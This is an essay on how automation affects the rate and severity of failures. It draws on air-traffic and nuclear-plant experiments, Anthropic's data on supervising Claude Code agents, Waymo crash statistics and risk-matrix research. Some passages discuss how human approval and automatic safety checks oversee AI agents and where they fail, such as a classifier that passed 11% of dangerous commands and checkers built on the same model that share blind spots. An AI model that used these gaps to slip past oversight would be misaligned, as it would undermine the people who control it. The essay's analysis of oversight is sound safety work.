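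They then looked for the effect in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, where licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with varying amounts of computer support. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they reported that situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. They did not find the predicted effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

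Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant had failed, while the computerised procedures kept working. Situation awareness was measured by asking crews which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. Eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference, and the study had no measure of normal performance to compare with performance after the failure. The crews' ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given those ratings little weight.

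The objection about the valve seems decisive on the main point. A computer aid that still works should help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so the result doesn't show how crews cope when the aid itself is wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their position, and in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) they again cautioned designers about the lack of evidence from complex work. That caution is also reasonable, because a flawed test of the effect doesn't show that the effect exists.

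Some evidence comes from professionals. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the aid that made recommendations did more harm. Jamieson and Skraaning's table of studies with professionals includes this experiment but lists only the benefit in normal operation. One experiment can't settle the question for every profession, but it makes it hard to believe that expertise alone protects people from an aid's errors.

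### Two experiments in air traffic control

Newer experiments at the University of Western Australia measured effects in seconds and percentages. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students watch a simulated airspace for aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. For half the students, software highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided which pairs needed action. For the other half, software resolved the conflicts by itself. Both programs failed on the same six of 30 conflicts.

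Students with the more automated program took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but they didn't overlook significantly more of them. Across both groups, students were less likely to catch a failure when their workload or fatigue rose above their own average, so a heavier workload and fatigue are dangers, as well as having too little to do.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 192 participants, but the software failed only once. Some participants had both kinds of help together.

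| Help the participants had | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

People with reliable highlighting noticed the failure to resolve a conflict 23.6 seconds sooner than people without it. But the worst result came from the least automated arrangement, in which software only highlighted aircraft and people did everything else. A simple version of the lumberjack effect predicts that the most automated arrangement would produce the worst result. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the highlighting to decide where to look.

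A company could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose software flags suspicious invoices and a clerk pays the rest. The software has no authority over money, so it would rank low on most scales of automation. But if the clerk reads only the flagged invoices, the clerk will pay any fraudulent invoice the software misses.

Highlighting did much worse here than in the other experiment, which is odd. One possible reason is that the students in the study by Griffiths and colleagues saw six failures and could learn from them, while these participants saw only one. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changes how people use an aid more than a run of good experience does. If so, rarity may itself make failures worse. Supervisors will probably be unprepared for a failure that comes once in ten years, because they haven't had the weekly failures that would keep them alert.

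### From slow reactions to losses

These experiments don't measure the size of losses, and they can't show that automation makes its own failures rarer, because the researchers decide when the machine will fail. The experiments do measure how often people catch a failure, which affects the propagation probability, and how quickly people respond, which affects severity in some settings but not others. Knight Capital lost about $170,000 a second on average during its 45 minutes of faulty trading, so a 12-second delay at that rate would cost about $2 million. The same delay would usually cost nothing with an agent that pays one invoice every ten minutes.

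Supervising an AI agent also differs from watching a radar screen. A manager who suspects a problem with a payment agent can stop it without having to take over its work within seconds, so slow recovery matters less. Noticing the problem matters more and may be harder, because a wrong payment can look exactly like a right one.

### How people supervise AI agents

Detailed field data on supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company, which develops the Claude models, studied people who use its programming agent, Claude Code. By default, users had to approve each of the agent's actions, but they could switch this off. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is one stretch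 of work by the agent.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise but have shifted from checking every action to stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors people miss, and many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In 7% of cases, for instance, the user had enough help to carry on alone.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the agent may well have improved over those months, so the figures don't show that intervening less made failures rarer.

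Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other organisations had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where agents are presumably most likely to go wrong. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

A Claude model scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Few groups scored high on both. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while automatic cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Organisations may be giving agents the most freedom where mistakes do the least harm. However, a risk score of 2.2 seems low for a program that trades real money, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether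 the trades were real. It also couldn't see whether somebody reviewed an agent's work later, and its model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

These data describe late 2025 and early 2026. In August 2026 the company stopped asking most individual users and small teams to approve each action. Another program now checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly by how badly people reviewed actions. Users approve 97% of requests. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, the company replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

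The participants had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a finance manager would be. But even a manager who did three times as well would let most bad payments through. The participants also did worse as a session went on, which suggests that approval works worst for the busiest agents.

The same article compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which people approved actions and 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. So serious harm was less common with more automation, probably because the company had automated the checking as well as the work. The lumberjack experiments, by contrast, removed the person from part of a task without putting another check in the person's place.

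Anthropic had a product to promote, and users chose which mode to use. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of sessions with human approval and 3% of those with the automatic check, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all sessions with human approval and a slightly higher 0.072% of all sessions with the automatic check. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval does not keep people safe, but points out that the automatic check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the test.

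### Errors over many steps

An agent that works alone for an hour may take hundreds of steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If step failures are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, so an agent that seems nearly perfect in a short demonstration can fail at most long tasks. With 99.9% reliability per step, the completion rate rises to about 90%.

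The calculation assumes that no error is corrected, but programming agents often run their own code and fix what doesn't work. If an agent corrected half its errors immediately, its chance of finishing without a lasting error would rise from 37% to 61%.

Independence is also a strong assumption. Suppose an agent makes no errors on 90% of its tasks and gets one step in ten wrong on the rest, perhaps because those tasks involve a supplier with unusual invoices. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, but it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks without an error. When it does fail, it makes about ten errors in the same task instead of one or two. When errors cluster like this, bad outcomes are rarer but worse.

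The number of steps between checks also affects severity. If an agent makes one error at a random point in 100 steps and nobody checks until the end, the agent takes about 50 more steps on average before anyone finds out. If somebody checks after every ten steps, it takes fewer than five. Not all of those steps will depend on the error, but an agent that misreads a contract in step 3 may well repeat the mistake in the order, the payment and the accounts.

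The same arithmetic makes Anthropic's 0.8% less reassuring. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, the rate depends on the work. An agent that edits files may never take an irreversible action, while an agent that writes to customers takes one with every message.

### The same fault in many places

A flaw in an AI model can affect every company that uses it, while a clerk's misunderstanding usually affects only one. Suppose 100 companies use the payment agent that pays on its own, and each has a one-in-ten chance per year of the $5 million repeating fault.

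| | Faults are independent | All agents share the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| A typical year | About 10 companies lose $5 million each | No company loses anything |
| One year in ten | Much the same | All 100 companies lose $5 million each |
| Average total loss a year | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss for each company | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Sharing a model makes bad years rarer and much worse for the companies as a group. No single company would see this in its own risk assessment, because its expected loss is the same in both columns, but it would matter a great deal to a bank that lends to all 100 companies.

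Shared faults also weaken checks. Suppose an agent gets 1% of payments wrong, and a second program that checks its work misses 10% of those errors. One payment in 1,000 then goes wrong. But if both programs run on the same model and tend to misread the same invoices, the second might miss 80% of the errors. Eight payments in 1,000 would then go wrong, compared with ten if there were no second program.

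In the air traffic experiment by Bowden and colleagues, adding highlighting lowered the share of failures people missed by 8 points when only the resolving software failed, but raised it by 15 points when both failed. On those figures, highlighting reduces missed failures only if it also fails in less than about 35% of the cases where the resolving software fails. Programs from different suppliers might easily stay below that rate, but two programs built on the same model might not.

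### What would settle the question

Srivastava and Sah's expected-loss formula assumes that automation changes only the propagation probability. They propose using records of real incidents to test whether more automation leads to more harm. They want more than 500 incidents from fields such as finance, healthcare and transport, including at least 75 from systems with low automation, which would give the study a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference. Experts in each field would judge how automated each system was, and the researchers would also need the size of each loss and the number of deployments in which nothing went wrong.

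Existing incident collections can't supply most of this. According to Srivastava and Sah, most schemes for classifying AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database's, have no field for how automated the system was.

Even with that entry, a list of incidents doesn't show how many decisions the systems made, so it can't be used alone to calculate an incident rate. Suppose highly automated systems had 400 incidents in ten million decisions, and less automated ones had 100 in one million. The highly automated systems had four times as many incidents but a lower rate, at 40 per million decisions instead of 100.

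Near misses are just as important. Two companies could each report 20 wrong payments, but at one the agent made 20 errors and staff stopped none, while at the other it made 200 and staff stopped 180. The first company needs better checks and the second needs a better agent, but their incident reports look the same. Srivastava and Sah point out that aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses confidentially, while AI in healthcare has nothing as standardised.

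Public databases also mainly record incidents that are large or strange. A company whose agent only drafts payments could lose $400,000 a year to $2,000 errors without anyone outside hearing of it, while a $5 million error by an agent that sends payments without human approval might make the news. A researcher who relied on the news would therefore conclude that automation makes failures rarer and worse, whether or not it does.

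Even with good records, comparisons can mislead because organisations don't automate at random. If they automate mostly low-risk work, automation will look safer than it is. Srivastava and Sah suggest using rules that change the degree of automation at a fixed point. For example, if a company requires approval for payments above $10,000, researchers could compare payments just below and just above that limit, which should otherwise be similar. This comparison works well for ordinary errors, but researchers can learn little from it about payments of $1 million.

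The proposed study also focuses on how often harm occurs, although Srivastava and Sah list the effect of automation on severity as an open question. In the payment example, harmful events become about four times rarer when the manager stops approving payments, but expected loss more than doubles. Anyone who only counted events would therefore choose the most expensive arrangement. Measuring severity takes far more data, because the repeating fault causes only one in 200 of the harmful events when the agent pays alone. A complete record of 500 such events would include two or three caused by that fault.

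Companies could answer the easier half of the question fairly soon by choosing at random which small payments need a manager's approval and counting the errors in both groups, including those the manager stops. To study the rare faults, they would have to pool their records over many years. If they all used the same model, even reports from 100 companies might all describe the same fault.

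## How well can failure probabilities be estimated and rated?

In the payment example, the repeating fault has a one-in-ten chance each year. A real company would have to get that figure from somewhere, and it might not need to be very accurate. Call the yearly chance q, and assume it is the same whether or not a manager approves payments. Paying after approval and paying alone then cost the same when:

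$160,000 + $500,000 × q = $40,000 + $5,000,000 × q

This gives a q of about 2.7%. Full automation has a lower expected loss than approval if the fault is rarer than that, and a higher one if it is more common. The company therefore needs to know whether the fault's probability is above or below 2.7%. It can test the agent, look at the records of similar systems or ask experts.

### What a clean test can prove

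Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, an assessor can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the limit from about 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the assessor needs over half as many trials again to reach the same limit. When there are no failures, the limit means that a system with a higher failure probability would pass every trial less than 5% of the time, not that the true probability has a 95% chance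 of being lower.

Ordinary errors are easy to measure this way. If the agent gets 20 payments in 10,000 wrong, a test with 3,000 payments should turn up about six errors. The repeating fault is much harder to measure. To support the claim that its yearly chance is below 2.7%, the company would need about 111 years without the fault, or 1.1 million payments at its current rate. The choice between drafting and approval needs far less evidence. Approval is cheaper as long as the fault's yearly chance is below 48%, and five years without the fault would be enough to support that.

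A short record without failures is also weak evidence about the future. Someone who starts out thinking every failure rate is equally plausible, and then sees a system run for five years without the fault, should give it only an even chance of running another five without it.

### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the classic argument about these limits for software whose failure could kill people, such as an aircraft's flight controls. They considered a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this requirement fails once in ten billion hours on average. Testing one copy would therefore take an average of over a million years to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take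 114 years.

Developers normally fix each fault they find, so the software should get better during the test. Reliability growth models use that improvement to predict how reliable the latest version is. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes. But each remaining fault is rarer than the last, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

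Another idea is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed once in 10,000 inputs, and their failures were independent, two would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can verify independence by experiment at such low rates, because that would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly. The same objection applies when a company has a second AI model check the first and multiplies their error rates.

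In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about other kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice. Combining evidence from several sources supports stronger claims than testing alone, but they found it still falls well short of what the most critical systems need. The US military left probability out of its software categories for much the same reason.

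The argument is weaker for the payment agent. Butler and Finelli calculated how test time depends on how often a system receives an input, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. To meet the flight requirement, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, one that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input every day needs 16 months. An agent that handles 10,000 invoices a year receives roughly one an hour, and the company's requirement is much less strict than one failure in a billion flights. The company could run 1.1 million test payments in a few weeks if it had enough computers.

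Somebody must also decide whether each payment was right, as Butler and Finelli point out. At a minute each, checking 1.1 million payments would take one person about nine years. A program could do the checking if the company made up the invoices and knew the correct answers, but the test would then contain only situations that somebody had thought of. The fault in the earlier example starts when a supplier sells its unpaid invoices to a finance company, so a million invented invoices without that situation would not expose it.

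### When the approver leaves

The rule of three (3/n) assumes that the trials resemble the system's future work. If a manager approved payments during the trials, this assumption can fail as soon as the approvals stop.

The most obvious change when the manager stops approving payments is that nobody corrects the agent's errors. If 3,000 approved payments go through without a loss, that supports a rate of harmful errors below 0.1%. But if the manager was stopping 90% of the agent's errors, the agent could be getting up to 1% of payments wrong, and the rate of harmful errors could be ten times as high as soon as approval ends. The company can avoid this underestimate by counting errors in every payment the agent proposed, including those the manager rejected.

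The agent's inputs change as well. A manager who sees a strange reminder from a finance company may phone the supplier, so the agent never receives the second and third reminders that it would receive without the manager. Staff may also have kept the oddest invoices away from the agent while it was new, and the company will probably give it more kinds of work once it seems reliable.

The agent also works longer between checks. If a person used to check its work every 20 steps and now checks every 100, an agent that is 99.9% reliable per step has about a 10% chance of making an error between checks, up from 2%. The agent may also have to continue from its own uncorrected mistake, which it rarely did during the supervised test.

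A company can reduce the gap by letting the agent decide on every invoice while a clerk still makes the payments. This measures the agent's own error rate on real invoices, but not what happens after the agent acts on an error. To measure that, the company has to let the agent make payments alone, preferably with a low limit on the total amount paid.

Even a record of unsupervised work can go out of date when the developer updates the model. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modern AI to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation, and warn that a system may begin to fail in new ways. If the failure probability changes over time, old trials are weaker evidence about the current version, and the company may need to restart part of its count of trials.

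### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-measured case of a machine working without a person, because their operators have to report crashes to the US government. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the largest US fleet. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving on similar roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury or death. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than with human drivers.

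Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The counts below follow from its published differences.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Enough miles to compare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 crashes | About 180 | Yes |
| Airbag in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | Yes, for the fleet as a whole |
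| Death alone | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | No |
| Crashes on freeways | Not included | Not included | No |

Human drivers in the United States are involved in very roughly one or two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Even a fleet with no fatal crashes would therefore have to drive 150 million to 300 million miles to show that its rate was lower. One fatal crash, whoever caused it, would increase that distance by more than half.

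Waymo also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids mistakes that people make, but it can't show how often the software makes fatal mistakes that people don't, because a human driver started every simulated crash.

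The evidence also gets weaker when researchers divide the data into smaller groups. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues split 127 million miles by time of day and day of the week. Crashes with any injury were significantly rarer at every time. For serious or fatal injuries, the difference was significant only from midnight to 4 a.m., and from 8 p.m. to midnight on weekdays. Waymo's latest figures include nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

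An independent study by IIHS, a safety research institute funded by insurers, supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the cars drove few miles, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers had to judge which of the companies' reports described crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported.

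Of the 89 Waymo crashes that passed this test, 64 happened without a driver, and IIHS used only those for the driverless rate. It couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because the others don't publish their mileage. The evidence therefore shows only that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the city streets where Waymo operates.

### Are driverless crashes rarer and worse?

So far, Waymo's crashes have been rarer and milder than those of human drivers. About 6% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers would involve a serious injury or death, compared with under 2% of Waymo's. This is the opposite of the pattern in the payment example.

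Part of the difference in severity arises because driverless cars are often empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined US reports from all operators of automated cars and found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger on board. Somebody was hurt in 66% of the comparison crashes with human drivers, 28% of the driverless crashes, and 44% of the driverless crashes with a passenger. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Having fewer people on board does reduce injuries, but it isn't evidence that the software makes crashes less severe.

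Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer for the crash rate but a weaker one for severity, because such similar reductions don't suggest that crashes with injuries have become much less severe.

Jang also found that the way companies fill in the reports can distort a comparison. When only one vehicle was towed, it was usually the automated one, partly because operators collect cars that can't continue on their own, even after minor damage. Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash would therefore overestimate severity. Waymo also records its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote one. Counting only cars recorded as having no operator gives 456 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Including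 cars with remote operators raises the total to 576.

The mileage is also less useful for faults that all the cars share. If a bad software update could make every car in a fleet misread the same road sign, the relevant trials would be updates, not miles. Thirty updates without such a fault would support an upper limit of only about one in ten on its probability per update, even if the fleet had driven hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo pools miles across software versions because each version has too few on its own. This is a sensible way to measure the average across past versions, but it can't rule out a rare fault in the next one.

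### Asking experts

When a company can't count failures, it has to ask people who know the system. In a structured elicitation, several experts separately estimate a probability, usually with a range. They then compare their reasons and may revise their estimates before somebody combines them.

Suppose five engineers put the yearly chance of the repeating fault at 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The middle estimate is 5%, and the average is 11.5%, or 4.4% without the highest estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues would use the highest estimate, 40%. All four results are above 2.7%, so the company should keep the manager's approval whichever method it uses. The two engineers whose estimates are below 2.7% would disagree, and the report to the board ought to mention that.

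More discussion may not make assessors' estimates agree. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, studied how people rate the hazards of public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, which remained widely scattered even after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced the disagreement to differences in worldview, belief and psychology that assessors seldom state. They concluded that risk matrices used this way may give an untrustworthy picture of which hazards matter most.

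Engineers who have studied the same payment agent may agree more closely than people who rate leisure hazards, because they share more facts. But they can differ in how much they trust automation in general. On the military matrix, an engineer who expects a $5 million fault sometime in the agent's life would rate the fault Serious, while one who thinks it unlikely would rate it Medium. An official who sees only one of these ratings can't tell that another engineer would have chosen the other.

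### Optimism about new systems

Averaging many experts' estimates reduces random error but not a bias they share. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that people who assess AI tend to underestimate its risks. One reason is optimism bias, the habit of expecting things to turn out better than they do. Another is that a high rating can delay a launch or require expensive safeguards, so the team that builds a system has an incentive to describe its risks as manageable. An early estimate can also anchor later ones. A team that rated the payment agent Medium when the agent only drafted payments may start from Medium when reassessing it, and adjust too little.

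These concerns are plausible, but Murphy and Matthews take their evidence mainly from general research on judgement and organisations. They don't compare AI teams' estimates with what later happened, so their paper can't be used to work out how far to correct an estimate. Their examples of expensive failures, including Knight Capital, don't help with this because they leave out systems that teams correctly rated safe. Some biases can also make estimates too high. Murphy and Matthews note that people give too much weight to recent or memorable incidents, which could lead a company to overestimate the probability of a fault that has just been in the news.

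Their remedy is a list of 64 factors that assessors can check, such as how often incidents have occurred or how good the source data are. Assessors have less room for optimism when they check whether somebody ran a test than when they judge whether a system is safe. But the method still has to turn the answers into a score, and it does so by adding them up, as OWASP's does. It also counts a system's autonomy towards impact, whereas Singapore's framework counts it towards likelihood. If a company using both removed the manager's approval, the impact rating would change in the first and the likelihood rating in the second.

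A company could easily check whether a team is too optimistic. Before each change in automation, the team would write down how many ordinary errors it expected in the next three months, and someone would later count the actual errors. A team that regularly expected 10 and got 30 would have good reason to distrust its estimates of rare faults too, although a good record with common errors wouldn't prove that it could judge rare ones.

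### How people read a matrix

A correct rating is of little use if its readers misunderstand it. Most risk matrices number their categories 1 to 5, although each step may stand for a much larger increase than the numbers suggest. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested whether people notice this. In two online experiments, members of the UK public answered 18 questions comparing flood risks. Each step up the scales meant five times the likelihood or impact.

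The first experiment, with 1,426 people, tested the shape of the matrix. People with a standard matrix got an average of 7.60 questions right, and people with a short paragraph of text got 7.21. People with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner got 7.75. They did significantly better than the people with text, but only by about half a question.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Half saw the usual 1 to 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The meaning of each category appeared either in a separate key or directly on the axes (or, for text, in the paragraph).

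| What people saw | Average score with labels 1 to 5 | Average score with labels 1 to 625 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix, separate key | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard matrix, meanings on the axes | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Growing cells, separate key | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Growing cells, meanings on the axes | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Text, separate key | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Text, meanings in the paragraph | 7.09 | 9.19 |

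*Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu about this research, reports that people got 7 of 18 questions right with an ordinary matrix and 11 with the redesigned one. Most of the improvement came from the new labels, although the leaflet emphasises the growing cells. People scored 10.86 with a standard matrix that used the new labels, 0.19 below the full redesign, and 10.91 with plain text that used the new labels and a key. An organisation could therefore get nearly all the benefit by changing five numbers on each axis.

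Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could more or less read off the new labels. Sutherland and colleagues repeated the analysis without those questions, and the labels still made a large difference. The new labels also helped people who had used risk matrices before, whose average rose from 7.88 to 9.92. Yet when asked which labels they preferred, 42% of all participants chose 1 to 5 and 35% chose the new ones. An organisation that chose labels by staff preference might well choose the worse ones.

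Most of the participants were not professional risk managers, and they compared abstract flood risks for a small fee. Even so, people using the best design scored only 11 out of 18, getting more than a third of the questions wrong. Someone choosing between two ways to run an AI agent may do better with a sentence that gives the expected loss for each.

According to Sutherland and Protopopescu, coloured cells in a risk matrix made people favour changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. A manager with this bias might spend money on moving a fault from just above the Serious boundary to just below it, and ignore a larger reduction in risk that stays within one colour. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out of a matrix meant to inform people rather than persuade them.

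### False precision and hidden uncertainty

People draw two opposite conclusions from this. One is that companies should avoid numbers they can't support. A report that gives the repeating fault a 10% chance each year makes a guess look like a measurement, and a reader may multiply that 10% by $5 million and put $500,000 in the budget. Leveson objects to making up probabilities on similar grounds.

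The other conclusion is that likelihood categories also rely on guesses and make them harder to see. An assessor who rates a fault "Occasional" is guessing how often it will happen, but the rating doesn't show the guess, and other people may interpret the word differently. Grouping risks into one category also hides how much they differ (range compression).

The second conclusion seems stronger. People can correct a wrong number by comparing 10% with what happens across many agents, or with the 2.7% at which the company's decision changes, but it is hard to show that "Occasional" was wrong. Still, the first conclusion is right about how people read numbers. If a board will treat 10% as a fact however often the engineers warn it, a broad category may do less harm. It is better to give a range and show whether the decision changes within that range.

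Suppose the engineers agree only that the fault has between a 1% and a 20% chance each year.

| Setting | Expected loss if the chance is 1% | Expected loss if the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts, clerk pays | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Agent pays after approval | $165,000 | $260,000 |
| Agent pays alone | $90,000 | $1,040,000 |
| Agent pays alone, bank blocks payments after $800,000 | $48,000 | $200,000 |

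Approval is cheaper than drafting throughout the range, so the company can rule out drafting on expected loss without a more precise probability. Whether the agent should pay alone without a block depends on the true probability. With the block, paying alone is the cheapest arrangement throughout the range, and it would remain cheaper than approval unless the annual probability of the fault exceeded 40%.

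Sensitivity analysis repeats this calculation for the other uncertain figures. If the unblocked fault cost $2 million instead of $5 million, full automation would be cheaper than approval as long as the fault's yearly probability was below 8%, rather than 2.7%. If it cost $10 million, the limit would be about 1.3%. The company therefore needs to know more about both the cost and the frequency of the fault before it lets the agent pay without a block.

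Risk matrices can also show uncertainty. An assessor can mark every cell a risk might belong in, so the fault spans both Medium and Serious. An assessor can also move the category limits slightly, as in the tests JPT reported. If that reverses the order of two risks, the matrix gives no good reason to deal with one before the other.

Ranges can widen quickly when carried through a calculation. Wisakanto and colleagues liken their broad bands to probability bounds analysis, which calculates with a lower and an upper limit. In the earlier trading example, three steps with chances of 20%, 50% and 40% gave a 4% chance of a large loss. If the firm knew only that these chances were 10% to 30%, 30% to 70% and 20% to 60%, the chance of a large loss would be between 0.6% and 12.6%. The upper limit is 21 times the lower one, and a range that wide may not help the firm make a decision.

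An expert's range can also be too narrow. The engineers who chose 1% to 20% may never have considered that a supplier could sell its invoices, and calculations based on their range won't reveal the omission. That is a good reason to prefer safeguards that work across a much wider range of probabilities than anyone expects. The company would need 1.1 million realistic test payments to show that its agent is safe without the block, but could probably arrange the block with its bank in an afternoon.
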